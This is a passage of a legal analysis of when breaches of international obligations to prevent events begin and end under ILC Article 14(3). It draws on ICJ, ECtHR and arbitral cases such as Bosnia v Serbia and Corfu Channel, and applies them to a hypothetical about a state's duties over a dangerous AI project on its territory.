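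Ushakov doubted that the breach always started when the event did. He said it could start during the event or even afterwards, but he was content to leave the question to the second reading. He gave no example, but one might be a crowd that gets into an embassy although the police do everything they reasonably can to keep it out. Three days later the police could easily clear the building and choose not to. The breach probably starts on that fourth day, when the host's conduct falls short while the event is still going on, rather than on the first, when the host was doing its best. This reading fits the final text reasonably well, because the event must also be "not in conformity" with the obligation.

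The event may also end long before its effects do. If an attack on an ambassador lasts two minutes and he spends six months in hospital, the breach lasts two minutes. His injuries matter for reparation, but there is no attack left to stop. The host state may still have other duties. Sompong Sucharitkul told the International Law Commission that after the event the state had to mitigate its damaging effects, and Leonardo Díaz González mentioned the duty to arrest and prosecute an attacker. Sucharitkul saw mitigation as a continuation of the original obligation. Treating it as a separate duty seems clearer, because otherwise the breach could last as long as the damage, and the distinction between event and damage would be lost.

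The Commission's 2001 commentary uses the Trail Smelter arbitration as an example of a breach that continues. The zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, was about seven miles from the United States border, and its sulphur dioxide fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reprints the 1935 convention by which the two governments sent the dispute to arbitration. In the convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. The tribunal was to decide whether there had been more damage since then, what Canada owed for it, and whether the smelter had to refrain from causing damage in future.

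In 1938 the tribunal found damage between 1 January 1932 and 1 October 1937 and awarded $78,000. In its final decision of 1941 it found no damage in the following three years. It still ordered the smelter to refrain from causing damage and put its operations under a system of control, as the summary in *Judicial Decisions Involving Questions of International Law* (1941) confirms.

The Commission's commentary is a little too simple when it says that the breach in this case lasted for as long as the smelter continued to emit the pollution. The tribunal applied the rule that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Under that rule the event was the serious injury, not the smoke, and the injury had apparently stopped in 1937. The smelter kept operating after October of that year, and the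 tribunal merely limited it to 100 tons of sulphur a day during certain weeks of 1938 when crops were sensitive. The emissions therefore continued for three years in which the tribunal found no damage.

Trail Smelter is therefore a good illustration but a weak authority, because the tribunal was not asked to date a breach and Canada had already accepted responsibility for the damage in the convention. The tribunal also declined to decide whether the fumes had violated United States sovereignty independently of the convention. If it had held that the fumes violated sovereignty simply by entering the United States, the event would have been their crossing of the border, and the breach might have lasted until 1940 or later.

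The awards do show why duration matters for compensation. A tribunal first has to decide which injuries fall within the claim, and in Trail Smelter it did so by dates. In the International Law Commission's *1480th meeting* (1978), one member objected that reparation depends on how serious an event is and not on how long it lasts, but that is true only of the amount owed for a given injury.

Some duties require a state only to prevent an event from happening in the first place. The commentary's example is an obligation to prevent the publication of certain information. If a newspaper in A prints B's military secret on 3 March, the breach occurs that day and does not continue, even if the secret stays public for ever, because the duty has no further purpose once the secret is out. By contrast, a promise to keep the document off public websites could have a continuing breach, because removing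 the document would still serve a purpose.

### A dated example

Suppose a treaty between states A and B requires A to take reasonable care to prevent cyanide above an agreed limit from crossing the border in a shared river. A's inspectors would have found the fault in the dam if they had visited.

| Date | What happens | Position under Article 14(3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The treaty enters into force | A is bound by the duty |
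| 1 March 2027 | A stops inspecting a mine's waste dam | No breach of this duty yet |
| 4 June 2027 | The dam leaks, and cyanide above the limit crosses the border | The breach begins |
| 6 June 2027 | Fish die in B | Damage, which does not change the date of the breach |
| 20 June 2027 | A repairs the dam, and the cyanide falls below the limit | The breach ends |
| May 2029 | The fish stocks recover | The last effects of the breach end |

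In April 2027 B can ask A to resume inspections but cannot demand that A end a wrongful act. On 10 June B can demand that A stop the leak and make reparation. By July the leak has ended, but A still owes reparation for the lost fish, including losses in 2028 and 2029 that the leak caused.

Small changes to the treaty would change these dates. If A had to prevent serious harm to B's fisheries, the breach would begin on 6 June, when the fish died. If A had to prevent mines from storing waste above a marked level, and the waste passed the mark on 10 May, the breach would begin that day even if the dam held. If the original treaty expired on 15 June, the breach would end then, even though cyanide kept crossing the border for another five days.

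## How the Court applied the rule to genocide

The main judicial authority on Article 14(3) is a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia in March 1993, during the Bosnian war. Bosnia relied on the 1948 Genocide Convention, whose parties undertake in Article I to prevent and punish genocide. The Convention defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. On 26 February 2007, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

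### Srebrenica and Belgrade

The Court found genocide only at Srebrenica, although Bosnia had presented the whole war as a single genocide. Srebrenica is a town in eastern Bosnia that the United Nations had declared a safe area, and thousands of Bosnian Muslims had taken refuge there. The Bosnian Serb army, under General Ratko Mladić, captured it on 11 July 1995. On about 12 or 13 July, the army's leaders decided to kill the adult men. More than 7,000 men and boys died, and most of the killing took place between 13 and 16 July.

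The government in Belgrade had supported the Bosnian Serbs politically, militarily and financially since long before the massacre, and it continued to do so during the killing. The Court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, because the Bosnian Serb army was not an organ of the Serbian state and Bosnia had not proved that the army acted on Serbia's instructions or under its effective control. The Court also rejected complicity, which would have required Belgrade to help the killers while knowing that they meant to destroy the group. Bosnia had not shown conclusively that anyone told Belgrade of the decision to kill the men.

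By then Serbia had been under orders from the Court for more than two years. The Court can order provisional measures to protect the rights in dispute while a case is pending, and on 8 April 1993 it ordered Serbia to "take all measures within its power to prevent commission of the crime of genocide". Serbia also had to ensure that armed units it might direct or support, and anyone subject to its "control, direction or influence", did not commit genocide. The Court reaffirmed these measures in September 1993.

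The judges found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide. The majority included Bruno Simma and Awn Al-Khasawneh, who had both taken part in the International Law Commission's 1999 debate about obligations of conduct and result.

### What the duty required of Serbia

Most of the Genocide Convention is about punishment, but in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice treated prevention as a separate duty (paragraphs 425 to 427). It rejected the reading that the duty to prevent is just a duty to have criminal laws and enforce them. Nor does a state fulfil the duty merely by referring the matter to the United Nations under Article VIII. According to the Court's summary, the duty also implies that states must not commit genocide themselves, since it would be paradoxical to oblige them to stop others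 while leaving them free to do it.

In paragraph 429 the Court noted that treaties on torture, terrorist bombings and attacks on diplomats also contain duties to prevent, and said that the content of each duty depends on the treaty's wording and the acts in question. It declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent others from violating basic norms. State B therefore cannot use the case as the source of a duty about AI. But the Court described Article 14(3) as a general rule of state responsibility, so B cannot dismiss the timing rule as specific to genocide.

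In paragraph 430 the Court called the duty one of conduct and not of result. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, and it incurs responsibility if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped prevent the genocide. How much it must do depends above all on its capacity to influence people likely to commit genocide or already committing it. That capacity varies with the state's distance from the events and its political and other links to those people. It also has legal limits, because a state may act only within international law.

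Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, finds the passage about legal limits obscure. It probably means at least that the duty to prevent genocide does not permit measures that other rules forbid. He also notes that the Court went far in replacing the traditional test of jurisdiction with the vaguer test of influence. Under the new test, a state may have to respond to events far outside its territory. In 1993, Bosnia had already seriously considered suing other states as well, including the United Kingdom, for failing to prevent genocide.

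After dealing with timing in paragraph 431, the Court distinguished failing to prevent genocide from complicity in it. An accomplice gives active help and knows what the killers intend. A state can breach its duty to prevent by doing nothing if it knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger of genocide, even if it was not certain that genocide would follow.

The Court applied this to Serbia in paragraphs 433 to 438. It found that no other party to the Convention had comparable influence over the Bosnian Serbs, and that the 1993 orders had put Serbia under very specific obligations. It also found that the authorities in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once the Bosnian Serb army had decided to occupy the enclave. The Court's evidence included a meeting in Belgrade on 14 July, at which Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, pressed Slobodan Milošević,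 the Serbian president, to get humanitarian agencies access to the people of Srebrenica. The American general Wesley Clark also testified that Milošević later told him he had warned Mladić "not to do this", but that Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied saying this.

Serbia claimed that it had been powerless to prevent the genocide. The Court thought this hard to reconcile with Serbia's known influence and found no sign that it had taken any initiative. Bosnia had to prove only that Serbia had the means to try to prevent the genocide and manifestly refrained from using them, not that it could definitely have succeeded.

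### When the duty arises and when a state breaches it

Under paragraph 431, a state must act as soon as it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. It breaches this duty only when somebody begins to commit genocide or another act listed in Article III of the Convention (conspiracy, direct and public incitement, attempt or complicity). The International Court of Justice relied on Article 14(3) for the date of the breach. If none of these acts takes place, the state is not responsible, even if it could have acted and did nothing.

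The Court saw no contradiction in this, because an obligation can bind a state before the state can be in breach of it. It thought it would be absurd for the duty to arise only when the genocide started, since the duty exists to stop it from starting. Similarly, a borrower who must repay a loan by 1 June is bound from the day he signs, but he cannot default before that date.

The comparison is imperfect because the borrower does not have to do anything yet in April, whereas a state that knows of a serious risk must immediately use whatever means of deterrence the circumstances permit. A state that does nothing fails to do what the Court requires, yet it is not in breach. The Court cited the rule but did not otherwise explain this. Sompong Sucharitkul's 1978 account, in which the state owes its efforts in relation to a particular event, probably explains it best.

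The Court thus rejected Roberto Ago's view that prevention was an obligation of result, but kept the event requirement he derived from it.

Suppose state A learns in March that a militia in a neighbouring country is likely to commit genocide. A supplies the militia with fuel and could put pressure on it, but does nothing to prevent the genocide. The killing starts in June. In April A has a duty to act, but it has not yet committed an internationally wrongful act under this rule. Other parties to the Convention can ask the United Nations to act, but until June they cannot demand reparation for a failure to prevent genocide. A court will then examine what A failed to do in April and May. If the militia had disbanded in May, A's inaction would have had no consequences under Article I.

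Genocide consists of many acts, and the Court dates the breach from when commission *begins*. A's breach therefore begins with the first killings, when the militia has killed only a few of the people it means to kill. It may take much longer to prove that these killings were part of a genocide.

### Causation, and why Bosnia received no money

Ago had made a causal link part of the breach. Under paragraph 430, a state can be in breach even if it proves that its best efforts would have failed. The International Court of Justice said that this was generally difficult to prove, and that several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. The point about joint action is more persuasive. If ten states have some influence over a militia and each may plead that its own pressure would have achieved nothing, all ten may escape responsibility for a genocide that they could have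 stopped together. The Court kept only a weak form of Ago's condition, which is that the measures a state failed to take "might have contributed" to preventing the genocide.

The Court returned to causation when it considered reparation. In paragraph 462 it asked whether there was a sufficiently direct and certain link between Serbia's failure and the injury caused by the genocide. It would accept such a link only if it could conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Nobody had shown that Serbia's influence would have been enough to prevent the genocide, so the Court awarded no compensation. It treated its declaration that Serbia had broken its obligation as sufficient satisfaction. By thirteen votes to two, with Al-Khasawneh and Ahmed Mahiou dissenting, it also refused to order guarantees that Serbia would not repeat its failure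 to prevent.

Bosnia's own arguments made it harder for the Court to order more than a declaration. Bosnia's counsel had agreed that a declaration was the natural remedy for a failure to prevent. Its claim for compensation depended on Serbia having committed genocide or one of the related acts, and that part of the case had failed.

Gattini thinks that the Court's reasoning on causation contradicts itself. He argues that if Serbia's inaction made no difference, Serbia did not breach a duty to prevent, unless neglect alone can be a breach, which the Court had denied. In support he cites Ago's causal condition, as the International Law Commission adopted it in its 1978 commentary, but the Commission later deleted the article that the commentary accompanied. A rule can also, without contradiction, require both neglect and an event but no proof that the neglect caused the event. And the Court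 found only that Bosnia had not proved that action by Serbia would have prevented the genocide, not that the genocide would have happened anyway.

Gattini's objection to the all-or-nothing test in paragraph 462 is better. The Court asked whether Serbia's failure had caused *all* the damage from the genocide, and the answer was almost bound to be no. It did not ask whether earlier or firmer intervention would have saved some victims. Gattini points out that an omission can be one cause among several, and cites the Court's own judgment in Corfu Channel (1949). In that case, Albania had to pay for the damage when British warships struck mines in its waters, although the Court did not find that Albania had laid them.

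Corfu Channel shows that the Court can order compensation for an omission when somebody else caused the harm more directly. It does not quite prove Gattini's point, since Albania could have warned the ships, and a warning would probably have kept them out of the minefield. Gattini also accepts that the Court could have distinguished Corfu Channel because the explosions happened on Albania's territory. He thinks that even without awarding compensation, the Court could have ordered something for the survivors, such as treatment programmes or a documentation centre, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has done in other cases.

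The Court's two tests also leave a gap. If each of the ten states in the earlier example is in breach but none could have stopped the genocide alone, a court applying paragraph 462 to them one at a time might order none of them to pay. In the AI company example, under the Court's approach, A could not avoid a finding of breach by pleading that its inspectors would have missed the fault, but that plea might well save it from paying compensation. A court would first have to decide that causation plays the same role in A's duty as it does under the Genocide Convention.

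### A genocide that somebody else prevents

Suppose the militia is about to start killing and A still does nothing, but foreign troops disarm the militia an hour before the killing would have begun. Gattini asks why A should escape responsibility because others intervened. He recalls that Pierre-Marie Dupuy, who criticised Ago's use of the labels, thought a breach of a duty to make an effort depends only on the state's own conduct, not on whether it achieved the result.

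Gattini offers the Court a defence against his own objection, which is that one could normally hold the state in such a situation responsible for conspiracy to commit genocide or for an attempt, both of which Article III prohibits. This defence works if A's officers helped to plan the attack, in which case A is more than a passive state, but not for a state in Serbia's position. In paragraph 417 the Court rejected the conspiracy claim because the people who carried out the massacres were not Serbian organs and did not act on Serbia's instructions or under its effective control. The same reasoning would defeat a claim of attempt against a state that merely stood by.

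A better answer is in paragraph 431, where the Court lists the other Article III acts alongside genocide as events that complete the breach. On that reading, the militia's conspiracy is an event that A had a duty to prevent, even if the conspiracy is not A's own. A is in breach once the militia's leaders agree on the plan, even if foreign troops stop them from carrying it out.

The paragraph is not entirely consistent. Its opening sentence makes a state responsible only if "genocide was actually committed", but the broader version appears twice afterwards, including in the sentence about what follows if nothing happens, so the Court probably meant the broader version. It did not have to apply that version to Serbia, because genocide had taken place. B would also find it hard to prove a conspiracy to commit genocide that nobody carried out, since it would have to establish the intent to destroy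 a group without the killings as evidence.

Timing is also a problem. If A first learns of the danger when a spy reports the leaders' agreement, it was not careless before they agreed and could not have prevented the agreement. It could still have prevented the killings, but those never happened. One could argue that the conspiracy continues while its members pursue it, so A's failure to act after the report occurred during the event. The Court did not address this.

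The answer depends on Article III of the Genocide Convention, which singles out several early stages of genocide. Most duties of prevention have no such list, so under them a careless state has not breached Article 14(3) if others prevent the harm.

One argument for the rule is that without it, a court would have to decide how likely a genocide had been when none occurred, perhaps on the basis of intelligence that A refuses to disclose. This difficulty is real but can't be decisive, because the Court makes much the same kind of assessment when it orders provisional measures.

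### The days before 13 July

Gattini also doubts whether the Court's findings of fact fit its account of the law. If the Bosnian Serb leaders did not decide on the genocide until 12 or 13 July, it is not obvious how Serbia could have known of a serious risk of genocide before then. He argues that a general awareness of hatred between the two sides is not the same as awareness of a real and present danger. Serbia's conduct after the killing began would therefore matter most, and he finds it awkward to judge that conduct by a duty to *prevent* something that had already started.

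Article 14(3) largely removes the awkwardness, because the breach lasts as long as the event continues, and on 14 July there were still people alive whom Serbia might have helped to save. Gattini mentions this solution but thinks relying on Article 41(2) of the ILC Articles would be sounder. Under that article, states must not recognise or help to maintain a situation created by certain grave breaches. As he admits, this leads back to complicity, which the Court had rejected, so it is simpler to say that a duty to prevent a massacre lasts until the massacre is over.

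Gattini's doubt about what Belgrade knew is more serious. The meeting with Bildt took place after the killing had begun, and General Clark's evidence doesn't date the warning to Mladić. The Court dated Serbia's awareness to the decision to occupy the enclave, which the Bosnian Serbs must have made by 11 July. Gattini himself reports some of the best evidence of that awareness in a footnote. Lord Owen, an international mediator earlier in the war, told the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that Milošević, fearing a bloodbath, had helped dissuade Mladić from taking Srebrenica in 1993.

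This suggests that Belgrade understood what the fall of the town might lead to, and that it had successfully influenced Mladić at least once. A bloodbath is not necessarily genocide, so the evidence does not fully answer Gattini. But the Court required knowledge of a serious risk, and a risk can be serious before anyone has made a definite plan.

Gattini is right that the Court never said what Serbia should have done in those few days. Cutting off funds or imposing sanctions might have taken effect only after the massacre. Judge Peter Tomka thought that the Serbian authorities could not have prevented it. Judges Shi Jiuyong and Abdul Koroma thought that Belgrade had missed an opportunity on 12 July, when the Security Council demanded that the Bosnian Serb forces withdraw. The majority could leave the question open because it found that Serbia had done nothing. If Milošević had made even a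 weak attempt, such as a single telephone call, the Court would have had to decide how much effort was enough.

### Provisional measures before a breach

The Court can order a state to prevent genocide without first finding that the state has breached the Convention. It asks whether the applicant's claimed rights are plausible and at real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment. In its first order against Serbia, in April 1993, it said that it could not yet make definitive findings about the facts or who was responsible for them.

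An order for provisional measures creates an obligation separate from the one in the treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 2001, in LaGrand, a case between Germany and the United States, that such orders are binding, and in 2007 it confirmed that this had also been true of its 1993 orders. It found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had broken them. Judge Tomka, who had voted against the finding under Article I, voted for this one.

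This does not fully close the gap between duty and breach. The Court tied its finding to the massacre at Srebrenica and did not say whether Serbia would have broken the orders if it had failed to act and no genocide had followed. An order to take all measures to prevent an event could mean that the state must take them whether or not the event occurs, or that the state breaches the order only if the event occurs, as under the treaty. The Court can avoid this uncertainty if it orders a specific step by a specific date. For reparation, the Court merged the breach of the orders with the breaches of the Convention, so Bosnia received another declaration and no money.

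It did this in the case The Gambia brought against Myanmar in November 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. Myanmar's army had driven more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh in 2017. On 23 January 2020 the Court unanimously ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts and to report back within four months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*. It also ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence. Myanmar could breach the reporting and evidence orders even if no further act of genocide occurred.

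The International Court of Justice gave its judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on 19 November 2026, nearly seven years after that order. By nine votes to six, the Court held that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had made such a finding against a state. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court also found that Myanmar had breached the duty to prevent genocide and the 2020 measure on evidence. The Court applied a slightly lower standard of proof to prevention than to genocide itself, as it had in 2007.

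The finding on prevention concerned people whose acts were not attributable to Myanmar. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), these were non-Rohingya civilians who took part alongside the security forces. A state can therefore both commit genocide through its army and fail to prevent others from committing it. In the earlier case, Bosnia's counsel had treated prevention almost as an afterthought, on the theory that Serbia's commission of genocide eclipsed it.

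Akin reports that the Court again held that the duty arises when a state becomes aware of a serious risk, and that a state may not wait for a genocide to be *completed* before it acts. This holding is consistent with paragraph 431, under which the breach starts when the genocide begins. It doesn't establish that a state would be in breach if the genocide never began, and that question didn't arise on the facts, because the genocide had taken place in 2017.

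Myanmar must provide restitution, and compensation for whatever restitution cannot repair. The Court left the amount to a later phase and, unlike in 2007, also ordered guarantees of non-repetition. Bosnia received only a declaration, but we can infer little from this difference about causation in cases of failure to prevent, because Myanmar must also repair the damage from a genocide that it committed itself.

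South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza, filed on 29 December 2023, shows how long the parties may have to rely on provisional measures before the Court gives judgment. In January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to prevent and punish incitement, to enable humanitarian aid and to preserve evidence. It added further measures in March, and in May it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, though the judges interpreted that order differently. Israel denies that it has committed genocide, and none of these orders decided the question. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) gives 22 May 2029 as the deadline for Israel's last written pleading, so a ruling on the merits is unlikely before the second half of that year.

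Nicaragua's case against Germany is closer to Bosnia's, because it concerns a state's influence over others. In March 2024 Nicaragua complained that Germany was failing to prevent genocide in Gaza, among other breaches, by exporting arms to Israel and suspending funds for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. It asked the Court to order Germany to stop the exports and restore the funding. On 30 April the Court refused by fifteen votes to one, after noting Germany's licensing procedure and a sharp fall in the value of its arms exports to Israel since late 2023. Al-Khasawneh, the judge Nicaragua had chosen for the case, dissented. The Court did not dismiss the case, and it reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to an armed conflict.

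The event requirement makes a claim like Nicaragua's particularly difficult. Under paragraph 431, Germany can be in breach of its duty to prevent only if somebody has committed genocide or another Article III act. Nicaragua would therefore have to prove such an act by Israel or its forces, and Israel is not a party to the case. Germany argued that the Court could not decide the claim in Israel's absence, relying on the principle that the Court will not decide a claim if it must first rule on the responsibility of a state that has not consented. If careless inaction alone were enough for a breach, Nicaragua could have built its case on Germany's conduct and the risk Germany knew about.

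## Duties that are broken without any event

A state breaches some duties as soon as it takes a step it promised not to take, or omits one it promised to take, even if nothing follows. Nicaragua would have needed a duty of this kind in its case against Germany. In his seventh report to the International Law Commission, Roberto Ago distinguished these duties from duties to prevent by whether the direct object of the obligation is to have the state itself do or not do something, or to stop an event.

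### Tolerating a hostile group

Ago's example was the duty not to tolerate an organisation that trains on a state's territory to subvert a neighbouring government. The host state breaches this duty if it knows of the group and its aims and does not dissolve it. Ago thought the object of the duty was respect between independent states rather than the prevention of attacks, although dissolving the group might well prevent one. The neighbour can therefore complain about the training camp even if no attack follows. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states contains a similar rule, under which no state may "tolerate" armed activities directed towards the violent overthrow of another state's regime.

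The duty still depends on facts outside the government's control, because there must be a group to tolerate and the host must be able to act against it. In a case the International Court of Justice decided in 2005, Uganda complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels in the border area. The Court found that neither government had been able to stop the rebels there, and it refused to treat the Congolese government's inaction as toleration.

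State B could invoke this rule, without waiting for an attack, if people in state A were building an AI system to attack B and A's government knew it. The rule probably does not cover an ordinary company with a dangerous product, because the company has no such aim.

### Warning ships about mines

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice could not establish who laid the mines but concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. The Court's experts tested this by sending out a 27-metre boat without lights on a moonless night, and observers at an Albanian lookout post clearly saw and heard it.

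Because Albania knew of the minefield, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. The Court based these duties on general principles, including considerations of humanity and every state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. It accepted that a general notice might have been impossible if someone had laid the mines only the night before. But a lookout had reported the ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them directly.

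In 1978 Robert Quentin-Baxter asked the International Law Commission how the Corfu Channel case fitted draft Article 23. He said that Albania's breach lay less in failing to prevent the explosions than in failing to give notice of the danger. A duty to give notice was hard to describe as a duty to prevent an event, although he also thought that the result had to follow before the legal criteria were satisfied. Ago replied that everything depended on the subject matter of the obligation. He said that Albania's silence was a breach if it had a duty to warn, but that if its duty was to prevent the accident, there was no breach until the accident happened.

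Ago did not say which duty Albania had. If the ships had turned back at half past two for some unrelated reason, Albania would already have broken a duty to warn them, but not a duty to prevent the explosions. The Court did not need to choose between the two duties, since the ships had hit the mines and the two governments had asked it about responsibility for the explosions. Its criticism of the Albanian authorities for attempting nothing "to prevent the disaster" suits both readings. The duty to warn is the better reading, because the Court defined Albania's obligations as notifying and warning, and then examined whether there had been time to do either.

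If A's government knows that a system on its territory is about to cause harm in B, it probably has to warn B, and would be in breach if it said nothing. But this would not make the project unlawful, since A could send the warning and let the company continue. B would also have to prove that A knew of the danger. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they were in Albanian waters, though it allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence because a victim state can rarely investigate on another state's territory. Environmental law also imposes wider duties on states to assess risky projects and give notice of them.

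### Bans on development

Under Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. This duty applies directly to the state's own conduct, so a government that starts to develop such a weapon is in breach even if it never uses the weapon and nobody falls ill.

The Soviet Union secretly continued a large biological weapons programme after it joined the Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet Union was in breach of Article I before the leak because it was running the programme, and would have been in breach even if no anthrax had escaped.

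Article I covers what a state does itself, so it would not directly cover a private company. Article IV, however, requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" development on its territory. If A never outlaws biological weapons, it has probably failed to prohibit them, whether or not anyone is making one. Article 14(3) seems to cover the duty to *prevent* development, but the event would be the development of a weapon, not an attack with it. A careless state could therefore be in breach while a private laboratory was still developing the weapon.

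If A joined a treaty that banned the development of certain AI systems, as some drafts propose, B would likewise not have to wait for harm before alleging a breach. The Biological Weapons Convention does not define "develop" or mention research, and it allows agents of types and in quantities that have a peaceful justification, so governments can disagree about when permitted research became prohibited development. An AI treaty might have the same problem. B would still have to prove the date on which A's work became prohibited, probably without access to the laboratory.

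### Sending a person into danger

Jens Soering, a young German accused of murdering his girlfriend's parents in Virginia, was in custody in Britain when the United States asked for his extradition. In Soering v. United Kingdom (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that handing him over would breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. He faced a real risk of spending years on death row in conditions the Court considered inhuman. Britain would be responsible for exposing him to that treatment by sending him there, even though it would not run the prison.

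The breach therefore occurs on the day of the transfer, even if the person is never ill-treated. In Cruz Varas v. Sweden (1991), the same Court explained that it judges the risk mainly by what the sending state knew or should have known at the time, though later events can help to show whether the fear was well founded. The structure is clearer in Article 3 of the UN Convention against Torture, which forbids a state to expel, return or extradite someone if there are substantial grounds for believing that he would be in danger of torture.

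The forbidden act here is the transfer, and the risk at the destination makes it wrongful, so risk has a different role from the one B wants to give it. A court can easily date the breach because officials hand a prisoner over on a particular day. A has done nothing comparable if it merely allows a company to continue its work.

The Court also decided the case before the transfer, so Britain had not yet broken Article 3. It said it did not normally rule on potential violations, but made an exception because the suffering would be serious and irreparable. Britain extradited Soering in 1990, after the American authorities agreed not to try him on a charge that carried the death penalty.

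### Protecting life against a known danger

For decades, criminal groups, companies and local residents dumped, buried and burned waste in parts of the provinces of Naples and Caserta. The area, which Italians call the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), has about 2.9 million inhabitants. The authorities knew of the dumping from at least 1988. In 1997 an informer told a parliamentary commission that people were systematically burying hazardous waste there, and the state kept his evidence secret until 2013.

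In *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention. The decision was unanimous, according to Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025). The Court held that Italy had a duty to protect the applicants even though scientists could not say precisely how the pollution might affect each applicant's health.

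A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights explained that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights also covers people who survive, if there was clearly a risk to their lives. Where an activity is dangerous by nature, the risk must be "real and imminent". It is real if it is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and whether it is imminent depends on how close it is in place and time. The authorities must have known of the risk, or ought to have known. The Court then asks whether the state did everything that could have been required of it. Governments have a wide choice of means, and the Court does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. Even with this leeway, Italy breached the duty because it had no systematic and coordinated response. The Court gave it two years from the date the judgment became final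 to carry out detailed measures, including a comprehensive strategy and independent monitoring.

Frank Njenga said something similar about embassies in 1978, that the state owes protection and breaches its duty when it fails to provide it. Ago might have replied that an event had occurred, since people were living next to poisoned ground. The Court gives this reply some support, because it asks whether the state did what it should to prevent an applicant's life from being "avoidably put at risk". On that wording, exposure to the danger could be the event.

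Whichever description is right, years of actual pollution had accompanied Italy's neglect, and the Court turned away applicants who could not show that they or their relatives had lived in the affected areas. An AI system that has not yet done anything is a harder case, and its critics would need evidence of a danger that was ascertainable and close in time. Article 2 also protects only people within the state's jurisdiction, so A would normally owe this duty to its own residents and not to most people in B.

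### Cooperating against terrorist financing

Ukraine sued Russia in 2017 under a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, partly over money that people in Russia had raised for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. Article 18 of the convention requires states to "cooperate in the prevention" of terrorist financing by taking all practicable measures, including measures to prevent and counter preparations for it. Russia relied on the Bosnian genocide case to argue that it could not have breached Article 18 unless somebody had financed terrorism.

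The International Court of Justice (2024) rejected this argument in paragraph 138. Article I of the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent a harmful act, whereas the object of Article 18 is to foster cooperation, not to "directly prevent" the offences. A state can therefore breach Article 18 even if nobody commits the offence. This reasoning is very close to Ago's test, although the paragraph cites only the Court's 2007 judgment.

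The conclusion is sound, but the Court relies too heavily on the word "cooperate". Article 18 requires states to cooperate *by taking* practicable measures, and in the next paragraph the Court reads this as covering all reasonable and feasible measures to prevent the offence. Serbia owed a similar duty in 1995. The rest of Article 18 supports the distinction better because it refers to preparations, which come before any offence, and lists particular measures, such as making banks identify their customers.

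Although paragraph 138 removed an obstacle for Ukraine, the International Court of Justice found no breach of Article 18. The Court held that the convention does not cover a state's own policy of financing terrorism, and that weapons are not "funds". It also found that Ukraine had not identified specific measures that Russia should have taken to stop private financiers.

Ukraine did succeed under Article 9, which requires a state to investigate when it receives information that an alleged offender may be on its territory. The state can ignore unsubstantiated allegations, but nobody has to establish the offence first, since an investigation is how the state finds out whether there was one. In August 2014 Ukraine sent Russia two diplomatic notes with names and account details. Almost a year later, Russia appeared not to have identified several of the suspects. The judges found this breach by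 thirteen votes to two and rejected Ukraine's other claims under the convention by ten to five, according to the International Court of Justice's press release *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024).

The same two notes were not detailed enough to oblige Russia to freeze the money, because that duty requires reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use the funds for terrorism. If an AI treaty had a similar structure, a well-documented letter from B might oblige A to investigate a company long before A had to stop the company's work. A would breach the treaty by failing to investigate, even if the company turned out to be harmless.

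### When one duty has two wordings

An obvious problem with Ago's test is that lawyers can often describe the same duty in two ways. "Do not tolerate hostile groups" can become "prevent hostile groups from forming", and "protect the embassy" can become "post enough guards". If the wording decides the date of the breach, each side will choose the wording that suits it. Ago partly accepted this in his reply about pollution, when he told the International Law Commission that states could pursue the same aim through either kind of obligation.

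The Bosnian case makes the difficulty worse, because the Court called Serbia's duty one of conduct but still required an event for a breach. Showing that a duty concerns conduct is therefore not enough to establish when it was breached.

However, rewording a duty often changes less than it seems to. If the duty about hostile groups is really a duty to prevent them from forming, the event is the group's formation, which still comes before any attack. For a private laboratory under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, the event would be the development of the weapon, which also comes before any attack. In such cases, B can therefore accept Article 14(3) and still complain early.

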